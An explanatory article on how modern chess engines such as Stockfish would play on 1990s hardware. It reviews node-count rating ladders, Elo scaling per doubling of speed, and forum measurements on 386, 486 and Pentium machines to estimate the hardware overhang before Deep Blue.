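# Running modern chess and Go engines on old hardware to separate software progress from hardware progress

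## What the tests compare: engines, ratings and machines

Chess programs are almost as old as electronic computers. The mathematician Claude Shannon set out their basic design in 1949. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, and no human player can now compete with the best programs. Programs improved because computers became faster and programmers found better ways to use them. The historical record mixes the two gains because new programs usually ran on the newest machines their makers could get.

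One way to separate software progress from hardware progress is to run a modern program on an old computer, or at an old computer's speed, and see how well it plays. Suppose a current program on a home PC from 1997 could hold its own against Kasparov. Then home PCs were already powerful enough when IBM built its supercomputer, and only the program was missing. If it could not, beating him required more computing power than a home PC had. Testers have tried this mostly with chess and less often with Go.

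### How an engine chooses a move

An engine is a program that chooses moves in a board game. A chess engine's strength comes from evaluation and search.

Evaluation turns a position into a number, usually in hundredths of a pawn. Kenneth Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives the customary piece values as 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, around 500 for a rook and 850 to 1,000 for a queen. A hand-written evaluation is a formula that starts from these values, then adds or subtracts for such things as advanced pawns, freedom of movement and king safety. People chose these terms and then tuned their weights, in recent years through huge numbers of test games. Many newer engines use a neural network instead.

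An engine searches by trying each of its legal moves, each reply, each answer to the reply, and so on to some depth, and evaluating the positions at the end. It then works backwards, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself. Chess programmers count depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one player, and call each position examined a node. A typical position offers 30 to 40 legal moves, so a full search to 12 plies would take more than a billion billion nodes, too many for any computer to examine during a game.

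The first big saving is alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the engine has found that one move leaves it slightly ahead whatever the opponent does. If it then finds a reply to a second move that wins its queen without compensation, it can drop that move without examining the other replies. The saving depends on the order in which the engine tries moves. Trying the worst moves first saves nothing, but trying the best first cuts the number of nodes to roughly the square root of the full count, so the engine can search about twice as deep in the same time. Without good move ordering, reaching that depth as quickly would take much faster hardware.

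A chess engine that stops searching in the middle of an exchange of pieces will misjudge who is winning, so engines follow captures to their end before they evaluate a position. This is called quiescence search. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played as well as a program without it that looked four plies deeper. Searching four extra plies usually multiplies the number of nodes by up to a thousand, while quiescence search multiplies it by two to four. Adding quiescence search therefore improved play about as much as running the program on a machine perhaps a few hundred times faster.

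Later techniques made the search grow more slowly with depth. Regan estimates that with alpha-beta pruning alone, each additional ply multiplies the number of nodes by about 6. Modern engines bring that factor below 2, and much of the gain comes from late move reductions. The engine ranks the moves by their results in the previous, shallower search, then searches the first few to full depth and the rest several plies shallower. Another technique, the null move, lets the opponent move twice in a row. If the engine's position still looks good enough after that, the line probably needs no closer look.

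With a million nodes, an engine can search between seven and eight plies deep at an effective branching factor of 6, and about twenty at a factor of 2. The deeper search covers most side lines less thoroughly and can miss a quiet winning move in one of them, but the extra depth more than makes up for this. Doubling the machine's speed adds a whole ply to the newer kind of search and less than half a ply to the older kind.

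Engines also keep a hash table, a block of memory for positions they have already searched. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, and the engine can then reuse the stored value instead of searching the position again. Old computers had little memory for this table, so a test that copies only an old machine's speed leaves out the effect of its limited memory.

### What a rating measures

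Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for human tournaments. If *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course notes, works through the case of a player rated 1950 against one rated 1750. The difference is 200, and the stronger player's expected score comes out at 0.76, or 76 points from a hundred games. Only the difference enters the formula. One could add 500 to every rating in the world and no prediction would change, which is why a number from a list of engines and a number from a list of people need some link between them before anyone can compare them.

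Testers use the formula in reverse. They play a few hundred games, take the score *s* and solve for the gap: *d* = 400 × log₁₀(*s*/(1−*s*)). This works well when the match is close, because a little luck barely changes the estimate. Going from a score of 50% to 51% moves it by 7 points, while going from 98% to 99% moves it by 122. At 0% the formula has no finite answer, because a player who loses every game might be 1,000 points weaker or 5,000. In its rating rules, the world chess federation, FIDE (2023), treats the difference as "necessarily indeterminate" and enters a notional 800. If a newcomer scores zero in a first event, FIDE disregards the score.

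Engine testers often get results too one-sided to measure the gap between two engines. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), a post by hippke on the online forum LessWrong, describes one case. hippke matched Stockfish, a free engine that has been at or near the top for a decade, against Rebel 6, one of the strong programs of the 1990s, on the same modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games. Published ratings had put the two 1,129 points apart, with Rebel on a 90 MHz Pentium. By the rating formula, a gap that size predicts about three draws in a thousand games, so a clean sweep would happen roughly one time in twenty. At a gap of 2,000 points it would happen nearly every time, so the match gives a minimum for the gap but almost no other information about it.

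When one engine wins nearly every game, testers usually give it less thinking time, or fewer nodes, until the weaker one starts to score. Chess players call this time odds. The result then shows how many times more computing power the old engine needs, rather than a gap in rating points.

The two scales are connected because a faster machine can search deeper, which raises its rating. Ken Thompson measured this effect around 1980 by playing his chess machine Belle against itself at different depths. According to Regan, each extra ply added a steady 200 points or so at shallow depths, and in a follow-up experiment with Joe Condon the gains were smaller beyond depth 7. The Elo gain from a speed-up therefore depends on the starting depth.

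### Deep Blue and the home PC of 1997

Deep Blue was an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors running at 120 MHz, each controlling 16 chips built only for chess. (IBM's *Deep Blue* page lists 32 processors, but Hsu, who designed the chips, gives 30.) Each chip examined 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. All 480 could in theory reach about a billion, but in practice they sustained 200 million because dividing a search among many chips wastes some of the work. At three minutes a move, this came to nearly 40 billion positions per move.

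In a 12-ply search, one processor handled the first four plies, all 30 processors shared the next four, and the chips handled the last four and the quiescence search. The processors searched fewer than 1% of the positions, but they selected which lines to search more deeply and followed forcing sequences to about 40 plies.

Hsu estimates that an ordinary processor would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what one of Deep Blue's chess chips did with a single position, and on that basis puts the machine's sustained speed at about 8 trillion general-purpose instructions a second. IBM's page gives 11.38 billion floating-point operations a second, about 700 times less, presumably because it counts only the ordinary processors. A comparison with a PC can give very different results depending on which figure is used.

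hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) takes the 300 MHz Intel Pentium II as a common home PC of 1997. Commercial chess programs on home computers then examined some tens of thousands of positions a second, though speeds varied widely between programs. Deep Blue was thousands of times faster. *Chess*, a post on Jeff Atwood's blog Coding Horror, reports 4.45 million positions a second on a new PC in 2006, still about one forty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed. That year Deep Fritz, a commercial program, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2.

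The 1996 version of Deep Blue, which searched 100 million positions a second, lost its match to Kasparov. Hsu attributed the loss to gaps in its chess knowledge, which Kasparov found and exploited. For the rematch, the team doubled the speed and redesigned the chip to hold more chess knowledge, with weights they could adjust between games. Hsu considers the added knowledge more important than the added speed. The most famous "brute force" win therefore followed improvements in both, and the match alone can't show which one made the difference.

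Stockfish cannot run on Deep Blue's chess chips, because their move generation and evaluation were built into the circuits. Testers can instead ask how well a modern engine would have played on the ordinary computers of the day.

### Four combinations of engine and machine

With two engines and two machines there are four pairings.

| Engine | Machine | Did history produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1997 | Yes: the results of the time |
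| 1997 | Modern | Rarely: testers have to arrange it |
| Modern | 1997 | No: the engine did not exist |
| Modern | Modern | Yes: today's rating lists |

The historical record compares the first row with the last, and everything has changed between them. hippke searched a large public rating list for an old engine running on modern hardware and found none. Running a modern engine on an old machine bears most directly on Deep Blue. This is easier to arrange now, but it was impossible in 1997.

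The two mixed pairings can give different estimates of how much software contributed. In a made-up example, the old engine is rated 2,500 on the old machine and 2,800 on the new one, while the new engine is rated 3,000 on the old machine and 3,500 on the new one. Better software then adds 500 points on the old machine and 700 on the new one. Both figures are correct, so the share of progress that came from software depends on which machine is used to measure it.

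Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a reason to expect such a discrepancy in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), a post that offered prize money for running the experiment. He divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Programmers tune an engine for the machines they have, so a 1997 engine makes poor use of a modern processor. According to a reply under the post, almost no engine before about 1996 could use several processor cores efficiently. Conversely, a modern engine has features that help little at low speed.

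Christiano therefore asked for two matches, one on old hardware and one on new hardware. The first measures how little computing power the new engine needs to beat the old one. This comes closest to measuring pure software progress, though it may understate that progress because few people still work on making engines strong on machines with very little computing power. The second measures how much computing power the old engine needs to match the new one, so the result includes the new engine's adaptation to new hardware.

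Some of that adaptation happens at the level of single instructions. A chessboard has 64 squares, so when processors began to handle 64 bits at a time, programmers could store the positions of all pieces of one kind in a single machine word and work out moves in a couple of steps. It is hard to say whether that is a software gain or a hardware gain. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) filled in the same kind of four-way table for programs that solve logic problems, and they acknowledge at the outset that nobody can separate the two entirely.

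### Overhang, and the cost of making an engine

If the modern engine does play at championship level on the 1997 PC, then 1997 had a hardware overhang, meaning its machines were good enough for that result but the software did not yet exist. hippke's own test of Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine, pointed to an overhang of roughly ten years.

The term "overhang" comes from forecasting about artificial intelligence, where writers use it in slightly different ways. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a future in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone first writes the software, so one system would quickly become many. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* emphasizes new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently. Chess fits the second description more closely, since the number of copies of Stockfish running matters little.

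All of these definitions concern running compute, the computation an engine uses while it plays. Development compute is the computation used to make the engine, which goes into playing test games to see whether a change helps, tuning the evaluation, and training any neural network. It can be far larger than running compute. hippke notes that creating a neural network takes orders of magnitude more computation than running it.

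A modern engine on an old PC plays with the old machine's compute but was developed with modern compute. Christiano therefore wanted to leave out, or at least measure separately, any knowledge that took more computation to produce than the old engine's makers had available. Tables of perfect endgame play are easy to leave out because a tester can switch them off. No home PC of 1997 could have stored the tables for all positions with up to seven pieces anyway, since they fill 140 terabytes. The tuned weights of an evaluation formula are harder to leave out. They are a short list of numbers that would fit on any old machine, and a tester cannot remove them without changing the engine.

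## Slowing one modern engine down to old speeds

A tester can find out how Stockfish would have played on a 1997 PC by running it on a modern computer and limiting it to the number of positions, or nodes, that the old machine could have searched. This works because, leaving memory aside, an engine that examines a million positions will pick the same move whether a slow processor spends three minutes on them or a fast one spends half a second.

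Rating the slowed engine is harder. Full-strength Stockfish would beat it in nearly every game, so a direct match can't measure the gap well. hippke instead used a series of closer matches. Stockfish plays a copy of itself with half the time, that copy plays one with a quarter of the original time, and so on, and the tester adds up the gaps. These matches give only rating differences, so one version also needs a rating from an outside list. Each version is defined by the number of nodes it searches, so the tester also has to work out which old computer could search that many in a tournament game and when it went on sale.

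hippke built two such ladders, published in August 2020 and July 2021. Both used Stockfish 8, which has a hand-written evaluation.

### The 2020 ladder and the 2021 rerun

*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) bases its ladder on 10,000 simulated matches against slower copies of Stockfish 8 and, for calibration, several older engines. hippke limited the nodes per game, assumed a fixed thinking time, and expressed the resulting speeds in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), a rough measure of processor speed. To assign a year to each speed, hippke used old benchmarks and processor release dates.

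Stockfish 8 played at about 3,400 on hardware of 2019 and still at about 3,000 at the speed of a home PC of 1997. It fell to 2850, which hippke takes as Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS. Intel's 486 processor at 100 MHz manages 70 MIPS and came out in 1994. On these figures an ordinary desktop computer could have beaten the world champion three years before Deep Blue did, provided that a rating from an engine list means the same thing as Kasparov's. (The graph has a second curve for Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, which coped worse with slow machines.)

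hippke put the gap between Stockfish 8 and the engines people actually had at slightly more than ten years at its widest, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. By hippke's estimate the compute figures are off by perhaps 20% and certainly by less than 50%, and the dates by up to two years.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke's rerun, describes every step so that others can repeat it. It starts from the rating list of CCRL, a group of testers who play engines against one another under common conditions. CCRL rates Stockfish 8 at 3302 on a 2.4 GHz Athlon 64. hippke took the time control to be 40 moves in 15 minutes, or 22.5 seconds a move. Stockfish 8 searches 721,000 nodes a second on a 2.2 GHz Athlon, which hippke scaled up to 777,000 for the faster chip. A rating of 3302 therefore corresponds to about 17.5 million nodes a move. hippke assumed that the test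 computer was ten times as fast as the Athlon, so it needed 2.24 seconds to search that many nodes, or 90 seconds for 40 moves.

hippke then matched the version with 90 seconds against the version with 45, using cutechess-cli, a free program that plays engines against each other and reports the rating difference. After 100 games the gap was 14 points. hippke halved the time eleven more times, down to 4,300 nodes a move, and subtracted each loss from 3302. The bottom rung came out at 1903.

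To match speeds to years, hippke collected Stockfish speeds measured on real computers: 1,000 nodes a second on a 33 MHz 386 from 1989, 6,200 on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, 127,000 on a 500 MHz Pentium III from 1999 and 71 million on a desktop processor from 2021. In the resulting graph, Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level on a 1997 PC, while the PC engines of the day reach it around 2006. That gap is about ten years, compared with what hippke now called "more like a 15 years gap" in the first graph. hippke trusts the newer graph more because MIPS is only a stand-in for the speed at which Stockfish runs. In the first graph, a home PC running Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level three years before Deep Blue, and in the newer one it does so in the same year.

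### What a doubling of speed is worth

Chess programmers have a rule of thumb that doubling an engine's speed adds about 70 points. In hippke's ladder, the gain per step ranges from 14 points at the top to 335 at the bottom.

A larger test of the same kind comes from TalkChess, a forum for people who write and test chess programs. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos used Houdini 3, a leading commercial engine of the early 2010s, and fixed the number of nodes per move instead of the time. Laskos played 5,000 games for each of the six lowest doublings, about 2,000 for each of the next three and 1,000 for each of the last three. The final match alone took a day and a half.

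| Nodes a move (thousands, approximate) | Gain for Stockfish 8 (hippke, 2021) | Gain for Houdini 3 (Laskos) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | – | 303 |
| 4 to 8 | 335 | 280 |
| 8 to 16 | 201 | 237 |
| 16 to 32 | 277 | 208 |
| 32 to 64 | 86 | 179 |
| 64 to 128 | 175 | 156 |
| 128 to 256 | 53 | 136 |
| 256 to 512 | 67 | 134 |
| 512 to 1,024 | 108 | 115 |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | 35 | 93 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 28 | 79 |
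| 4,096 to 8,192 | 20 | 78 |
| 8,192 to 16,384 | 14 | – |

The two sets of results agree closely at low node counts. Going from about 4,000 nodes a move to 128,000 adds 1,074 Elo points to Stockfish 8 and 1,060 to Houdini 3. From there to 4 million nodes, Houdini gains 557 points and Stockfish only 291. hippke's gains for Stockfish are also uneven from step to step (86, 175, 53), while Laskos's for Houdini fall smoothly.

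Part of the difference at the top may be real. When a reader asked about it, hippke answered that engines differ, and that Stockfish's developers test their changes in very short games because they need thousands of them. An engine tuned that way could be unusually strong at low node counts and gain less from further search. In the TalkChess thread *[Oldies] What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz ?*, Eelco de Groot estimated very roughly that the developers' shortest test games give Stockfish about as much search as an old Pentium gets in 30 seconds a move. That is about 180,000 nodes, close to where hippke's curve begins to flatten.

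Still, the 14 points are doubtful. hippke's first matches had 100 games each, increasing to 1,000 only in the second half of the ladder. Even if four games in five end in draws, a 100-game match has a margin of error of about 30 points either way, so the true gain could have been zero or 40. hippke's sample command also includes no file of opening positions. If the matches ran that way, every game began from the normal starting position, where a strong engine playing itself draws most of the time.

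Later measurements of Stockfish suggest a larger gain from doubling the nodes. In *Real engine ELO*, the tester John Kominek answered De Billoëz (2026) with results for Stockfish 11, which still had a hand-written evaluation. Searching 537 million nodes a move against a copy searching 268 million, it won 122 games, drew 487 and lost 39, a gap of 45 Elo points. Kominek's test used thirty times as many nodes as the top of hippke's ladder, yet the doubling gained three times as many points.

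Draws also narrowed the rating gap in those 648 games. Stockfish with the extra nodes won three games for every one it lost, and the gap is 198 points without the draws instead of 45. Adam Hair made this comparison systematically with another engine, Gaviota, in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*. The gain from doubling fell from 194 points at 2,000 nodes to 124 at 128,000, but only from 265 to 245 when draws were excluded. Much of the decline in Gaviota's gain therefore came from games in which the weaker side made more mistakes but still drew, because a chess position can be fairly bad without being lost.

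Playing an engine only against itself can distort the scale in the other direction. Kominek played several versions of Stockfish against one another up to 262,000 nodes a move, and above that let each version play only itself. The ratings of Stockfish 10 and 11 climbed past 4000 without levelling off. Versions with NNUE, the small neural network that Stockfish has used since 2020, levelled off at around 3600. Yet Kominek is sure that Stockfish 15.1 would easily beat Stockfish 10 at equal nodes. Stockfish 10 and 11, which had hand-written evaluation functions, were better at exploiting the mistakes of their own slower copies. This effect is called self-play inflation: matches between versions of one engine tend to show larger rating gaps than matches against varied opponents.

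Stockfish 8 also uses a hand-written evaluation, and hippke built the 2021 ladder by fixing the rating at the top and subtracting the measured difference at each step down. Self-play inflation would make those differences too large and the slow machines look too weak. The differences near the top are small, and if that is an artifact, it makes the slow machines look too strong. We can't tell from hippke's data which effect is larger.

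### Ken Thompson's tests with Belle

*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) describes Thompson's tests with Belle, then the reigning computer champion, which limited search depth instead of time. In 1982 Thompson played versions one ply apart against each other, at depths from 3 to 8, and found an average gain of 246 rating points per ply. A year later Condon and Thompson played every depth from 4 to 9 against every other, and the average gain was 217 points per ply.

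Each match had only 20 games. In one of them, the four-ply Belle scored 5½ against the five-ply version, which implies a gap of about 170 rating points, but Heinz's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 20 to 430. Heinz reviewed all seven published experiments of this type and concluded that none had enough games to measure the differences reliably. A reliable measurement would need at least a thousand games per match. Every step of Laskos's ladder meets that standard, as do roughly half the steps of hippke's.

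Heinz then ran such an experiment with Fritz 6, a commercial program, in 17,150 games at depths from 5 to 12 plies. The returns from extra depth diminished, and the result was statistically solid. As depth grew, the deeper version won a smaller share of its games and drew more, while the share it lost hardly changed.

An extra ply multiplied Belle's nodes by about 5.5, nearly two and a half doublings, so its 246 points per ply come to 100 points per doubling. Houdini 3 gains two or three times that per doubling at low node counts. But a doubling gives a modern engine roughly a whole ply, so at shallow depths a ply seems to be worth 200 to 300 points to either program. At greater depths it is worth much less. In *Computer Chess Strength*, Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, put a ply at about 50 points in a modern engine and added that the extra ply often takes less than twice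 the time.

In a 2005 interview, Thompson recalled extrapolating from the early results, with calculations he called "really fake-y", that a program searching 12 or 13 plies would compete for the world title. Deep Blue's basic search was about 12 plies deep, so the estimate held up well.

### Two old machines at three minutes a move

A ladder in nodes makes it possible to estimate what a given old computer would have done with Deep Blue's three minutes a move.

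The 75 MHz Pentium searches 6,200 nodes a second, or about 1.1 million in 180 seconds. hippke guessed that Houdini 3 rates about 3200 with 4,096,000 nodes a move. Halving the node count twice, to 1,024,000, lowers the rating to 3200 − 79 − 93 = 3028. The Pentium searches about an eighth of a doubling more than that, which adds 12 points and brings the rating to 3040.

The 386, at 1,000 nodes a second, searches 180,000 nodes in the same time. Three more halvings, to 128,000 nodes, lower Houdini's rating to 3028 − 115 − 134 − 136 = 2643. Going from 128,000 to 180,000 nodes is about half a doubling, which adds 67 points, for a rating of 2710.

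On this estimate, a 1995 PC plays nearly 200 points above Kasparov and a 1989 PC about 140 below him. hippke's own ladder for Stockfish 8 gives higher ratings for the same node counts, about 3205 for the Pentium and 3000 for the 386.

The estimate combines Stockfish's speeds with Houdini's ladder. Engines count nodes slightly differently, and Houdini might have run faster or slower on a Pentium than Stockfish did. A larger problem is hippke's guess that Houdini would rate 3200 with 4 million nodes a move. Laskos used a rating of about 3170 for Houdini 3 at CCRL's normal time control, which another forum member put at around 65 million nodes a move, or four doublings from 4 million. By Laskos's rule of thumb, the gain from a doubling is about 18,100 divided by the square of the natural logarithm of the number of nodes, so the four are worth 78, 71, 66 and 60 points. Houdini with 4 million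 nodes would then rate about 2895, some 300 points below hippke's guess.

Lowering the top rating lowers the others too. The Pentium falls from 3040 to about 2735 and the 386 from 2710 to about 2405. One player's experience roughly matches the lower half of these ranges. In the thread where de Groot wrote, the user hammerklavier ran Stockfish 7 at 30 seconds a move on a machine searching 6,000 nodes a second, which is again 180,000 nodes a move, and estimated its rating at 2500 to 2600 from impression rather than measurement.

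A 1995 Pentium thus comes out between 115 points below Kasparov and 355 points above him, depending on the ladder and its anchor. At these node counts, the choice of anchor matters more than the exact speed of the processor, since doubling the Pentium's speed would add only about 90 points on Laskos's ladder.

hippke's anchor for Stockfish 8 has a milder fault of the same sort. CCRL sets 15 minutes for 40 moves on an Intel i7-4770K, a much faster chip than the Athlon, and adjusts the time for other machines. The list used to have the name 40/40, and Graham Banks of CCRL wrote in *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (8th February 2020)* (2020) that only the name had changed. If Stockfish 8 really had 40 minutes on the Athlon, then 3302 belongs to 47 million nodes a move and not to 17.5 million. On hippke's flat curve the difference is worth only about 20 points, but at 45 points a doubling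 it would be more than 60.

### From nodes to years

The last step of the method converts a node count into a date, and there are signs in both ladders that this conversion went wrong.

On the 2021 ladder, the engine reaches a rating of 2850 at about 83,000 nodes a move. To date the older speeds, hippke relied mostly on two points, 200,000 nodes a second in 2000 and 100 million in 2022. A line through those points puts 83,000 nodes *a second* in 1997, the year hippke gives. That date is right only if the PC gets one second a move. With three minutes a move, it needs to search only 460 nodes a second, and the 386 of 1989 already searched twice that.

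Something similar seems to have happened in 2020. hippke later gave a reader the MIPS values and ratings behind the graph. The MIPS values from 17,476 down to 4.3 match the thousands of nodes per move in the 2021 table, and the ratings differ by at most 45 points between the two versions, so the 2020 graph apparently treated one MIPS as a thousand nodes per move. According to the benchmarks hippke cites, a processor searches 20 to 47 nodes per second for each MIPS, so a one-MIPS processor would need 21 to 50 seconds to search a thousand nodes. At three minutes per move, the 486 would have searched several times more nodes than the graph assumed and rated 3,000 to 3,100 on hippke's ladder instead of 2,850.

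Correcting the time control makes the old machines look so much stronger that Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level on a PC slower than any on hippke's list. This result is hard to believe, which is another reason to suspect that the flat steps at the top of the ladder are too small.

The speeds are also uncertain. hippke's figure of 6,200 nodes a second for the Pentium 75 matches a measurement in *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* by hammerklavier, who used Stockfish 6 because later versions would not compile for such old chips. But the benchmark list that hippke cited in 2020 gives only 5,626 for a 150 MHz Pentium, which has twice the clock speed. The versions of Stockfish differed, and the machines may have been set up differently too. hammerklavier had entered a 133 MHz Pentium in a public benchmark list at 6,000 nodes a second with its cache switched off, and anyone who did not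 know about the cache would think the chip was very slow. Nobody has confirmed that the 150 MHz Pentium's cache was also off.

hippke used the Pentium 150 to check whether MIPS is a fair guide to Stockfish's speed. The chip has 282 MIPS, which makes 20 nodes a second per MIPS. A modern Ryzen processor with 304,510 MIPS searches 14.4 million nodes a second, or 47 per MIPS. hippke printed these two ratios the wrong way round, but drew the conclusion that fits the correct ones, namely that old machines get less out of each MIPS and the overhang is slightly smaller than it looked. If the Pentium 150 actually ran at twice the speed of the Pentium 75, it would get 44 nodes per MIPS, nearly the same as the Ryzen, and the correction would disappear.

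hippke also simplified memory, keeping the hash table at 1 GB throughout, while hammerklavier's old machines had room for 4 to 16 MB. hippke guessed that correcting for this would shorten the overhang by less than a year. hippke ran Stockfish 8 unchanged, and thought that a version rewritten for the old processors might be faster by "a factor of a few", which would lengthen the overhang.

Stockfish ran 127 times as fast on a Pentium III from 1999 as on a 386 from 1989, which is about seven doublings in ten years. At that rate, an error of a factor of two moves the date by about 17 months.

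| Possible error | Factor | Shift in date |
|---|---|---|
| hippke's upper limit for errors in compute | 1.5 | 10 months |
| Pentium 150 slower than expected from the Pentium 75 | 2.2 | 1.6 years |
| Nodes per MIPS, old against new processor | 2.4 | 1.8 years |
| 22.5 seconds a move instead of 180 | 8 | 4.3 years |
| Nodes a move taken for nodes a second, at 180 seconds a move | 180 | 10.7 years |

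Benchmark errors are small compared with an overhang of ten years, as hippke argued, but errors about thinking time are not. An error in the anchor, the rating assumed for the engine at a known node count, can also shift the date by years. On Laskos's ladder, which has the better data, if Houdini 3 rates 3200 with 4 million nodes, it needs about 370,000 nodes to play at 2850. At three minutes a move that is 2,000 nodes a second, which PCs reached around 1991, by interpolation between hippke's machines. If it rates 2895, it needs 2.8 million nodes, or 15,000 a second, which PCs reached early in 1996. Even the later date is before the match of May 1997, but only by about a year, and one benchmark as bad as the Pentium 150's would cancel that lead.

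## Running modern engines on real old machines and in old memory sizes

hammerklavier, whose measurements on the 386 and the 75 MHz Pentium match the speeds that hippke used, tried for more than two years to build a version of Stockfish that would start on a 386, a processor Intel launched in 1985. It finally worked in April 2017, after eight hours at a stretch, and only with Stockfish 6, a 2015 release with a hand-written evaluation.

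The obstacle was the compiler, the program that turns source code into processor instructions. Later versions of Stockfish use a newer edition of C++. Another member, bnemias, explained in hammerklavier's thread that compilers for this edition build programs that need a newer version of Windows than these machines run. Some of the compiled programs also would not run on old processors, even after bnemias had switched off the instructions those processors lack.

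### Speeds on a 386, a 486 and a Pentium

| Machine | Stockfish | Nodes a second | Memory (hash table) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386, 33 MHz | 6 | about 1,000 | 16 MB (4 MB) | hammerklavier |
| 486, 33 MHz | 6 | 500, rising to 1,000; elsewhere 2,000 | 48 MB (16 MB) | hammerklavier |
| 486, 75 MHz | 6 | about 1,000 | 12 MB | hammerklavier |
| AMD 5x86 (a fast 486), 133 MHz | 6 | 1,400 to 2,000 | 48 MB (16 MB) | hammerklavier |
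| Pentium, 75 MHz | 6 | 6,200 to 7,400 | 64 MB (16 MB) | hammerklavier |
| "Pentium II", 133 MHz, cache off | 7 | 6,000 | not stated | hammerklavier |
| MIPS 4KEc, 150 MHz | 6 | 5,000 | not stated | bnemias |

The 75 MHz 486 comes from a later post, *My Stockfish Setup!!! 486 dx 75mhz Video!* (hammerklavier, 2023). The Pentium II line began at 233 MHz, so hammerklavier either meant an ordinary Pentium or had lowered the clock speed.

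The 486-class machines differ fourfold in clock speed, but Stockfish runs at 1,000 to 2,000 nodes a second on all of them, probably because of slow main memory. The 75 MHz chip accesses memory at 25 MHz and the 133 MHz chip at 33 MHz. Stockfish is far too big for the few kilobytes of cache in these processors, so they spend much of their time waiting for memory. The Pentium 75 has a memory connection twice as wide, running at 50 MHz, which would explain much of its lead. hammerklavier also attributed some of the lead to the compiler, which has special settings for the Pentium.

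The reported speeds for the 33 MHz 486 differ by a factor of two. hammerklavier's first post gives 500 nodes a second at the start and 1,000 after three minutes. A later recap by Vinvin, another member, gives 2,000 for the 486 and 1,000 for the 386 at the same clock speed. A 486 does roughly twice as much work per clock cycle as a 386, so the recap makes more sense on that point. But if the recap is right, the AMD chip is no faster than the 486 despite having four times the clock speed.

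Estimates made before anyone had a working build were mostly too high. In October 2016, Vinvin (2016) asked in *What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz* how fast Stockfish would run on a 486. bnemias had measured 5,000 nodes a second on a 150 MHz MIPS chip, which bnemias considered very close to a 50 MHz 486 for chess. That would give a 33 MHz 486 about 3,300 nodes a second, well above either later measurement, though bnemias expected to be no more than 20% off. MikeB, who started from the speeds of the program Crafty, estimated 1,000.

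### How strong would it have been?

Hardly anyone has played rated games with modern engines on old machines, so their ratings there are mostly guesses. MikeB assumed 50 points per doubling of speed and estimated Stockfish's rating on a 33 MHz 486 at about 2600. The best program of the period, Chess Genius 1.0, was rated 2140 on that machine after 483 games. In the thread *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level* (Blass, 2020), the tester mehmet123 estimated that Stockfish 11 would reach 2650 to 2700 on a 386, given a strong opening book and long games, and thought that on a Pentium 75 it could beat Magnus Carlsen, then world champion. MikeB had just said in the same thread that a 386 would fall short of grandmaster strength.

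Two small matches give these guesses some support. In one, MikeB cut Stockfish's thinking time to 1/2400 to imitate a 33 MHz 486, then played 40 one-minute games against Zappa 1.1, an engine rated 2604. Stockfish won 21, drew 13 and lost 6, for a rating of 2722, give or take 90. A real 486 given three minutes a move would have had dozens of times more thinking time.

bnemias used the MIPS chip to play 14 games against M-Chess, a leading PC program of the early 1990s. M-Chess ran on a much faster machine at 300,000 nodes a second, 60 times Stockfish's speed. Stockfish scored 12½. That implies a lead of about 370 points, although 14 games can't fix it closely. bnemias remembered M-Chess as a 2400 player on a real 486, where it searched about 2,000 nodes a second, and guessed 2600 to 2800 for Stockfish on similar hardware. The match suggests more. Its M-Chess had 150 times its old speed, which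 should have lifted it well above 2400, and it still lost badly.

### What a small memory takes away

hammerklavier's machines had plenty of memory for their day, and in that respect the tests make typical old machines look better than they were. Vinvin recalled in *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz* that a 486 usually came with 4 to 8 MB, enough for Windows 3.1 and a few applications. bnemias thought that nobody could fit more than 32 MB into one, but hammerklavier's had 48 MB. Zenmastur, who bought 4 GB of memory chips for an employer around 1994, may have had 64 MB at home. A rich enthusiast could assemble a machine with about ten times the memory of a home PC.

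A small memory limits the size of the hash table, but this matters little on a 386 or a Pentium because they search too slowly to fill it. Stockfish needs about ten bytes to store a position, so the 386's 4 MB table holds nearly 400,000 positions. At 1,000 nodes a second, the machine examines only 180,000 in three minutes. The Pentium's 16 MB table holds about 1.6 million positions, and the machine examines 1.1 million in that time. mehmet123 also noted, in reply to a question about hash size, that old computers had small tables but were slow to fill them.

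The hash table matters more on smaller machines. In 1987 Fidelity sold two chess computers with the same 12 MHz processor, one with a 16 KB hash table and one with 128 KB. According to a description Vinvin posted in reply to Pope (2024), in *FIDE & Google Efficient Chess AI Challenge*, the larger table made the machine 20 to 60% faster in the middlegame, three to six times as fast in endings with only kings and pawns, and about 200 times as fast in certain positions. For most of the game, eight times the memory therefore helped less than doubling the speed would have.

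Modern engines also keep history tables, which record the moves that have worked well elsewhere in the search so that the engine can try them first and search the others less deeply. The simplest kind has 768 entries, one for each piece on each square. A continuation history has an entry for each pair of successive moves, or nearly 590,000 (768 × 768). At two bytes each, these entries fill more than a megabyte, a large part of a home 486's memory. An engine without these tables has to order its moves by cruder rules, which makes late move reductions less effective.

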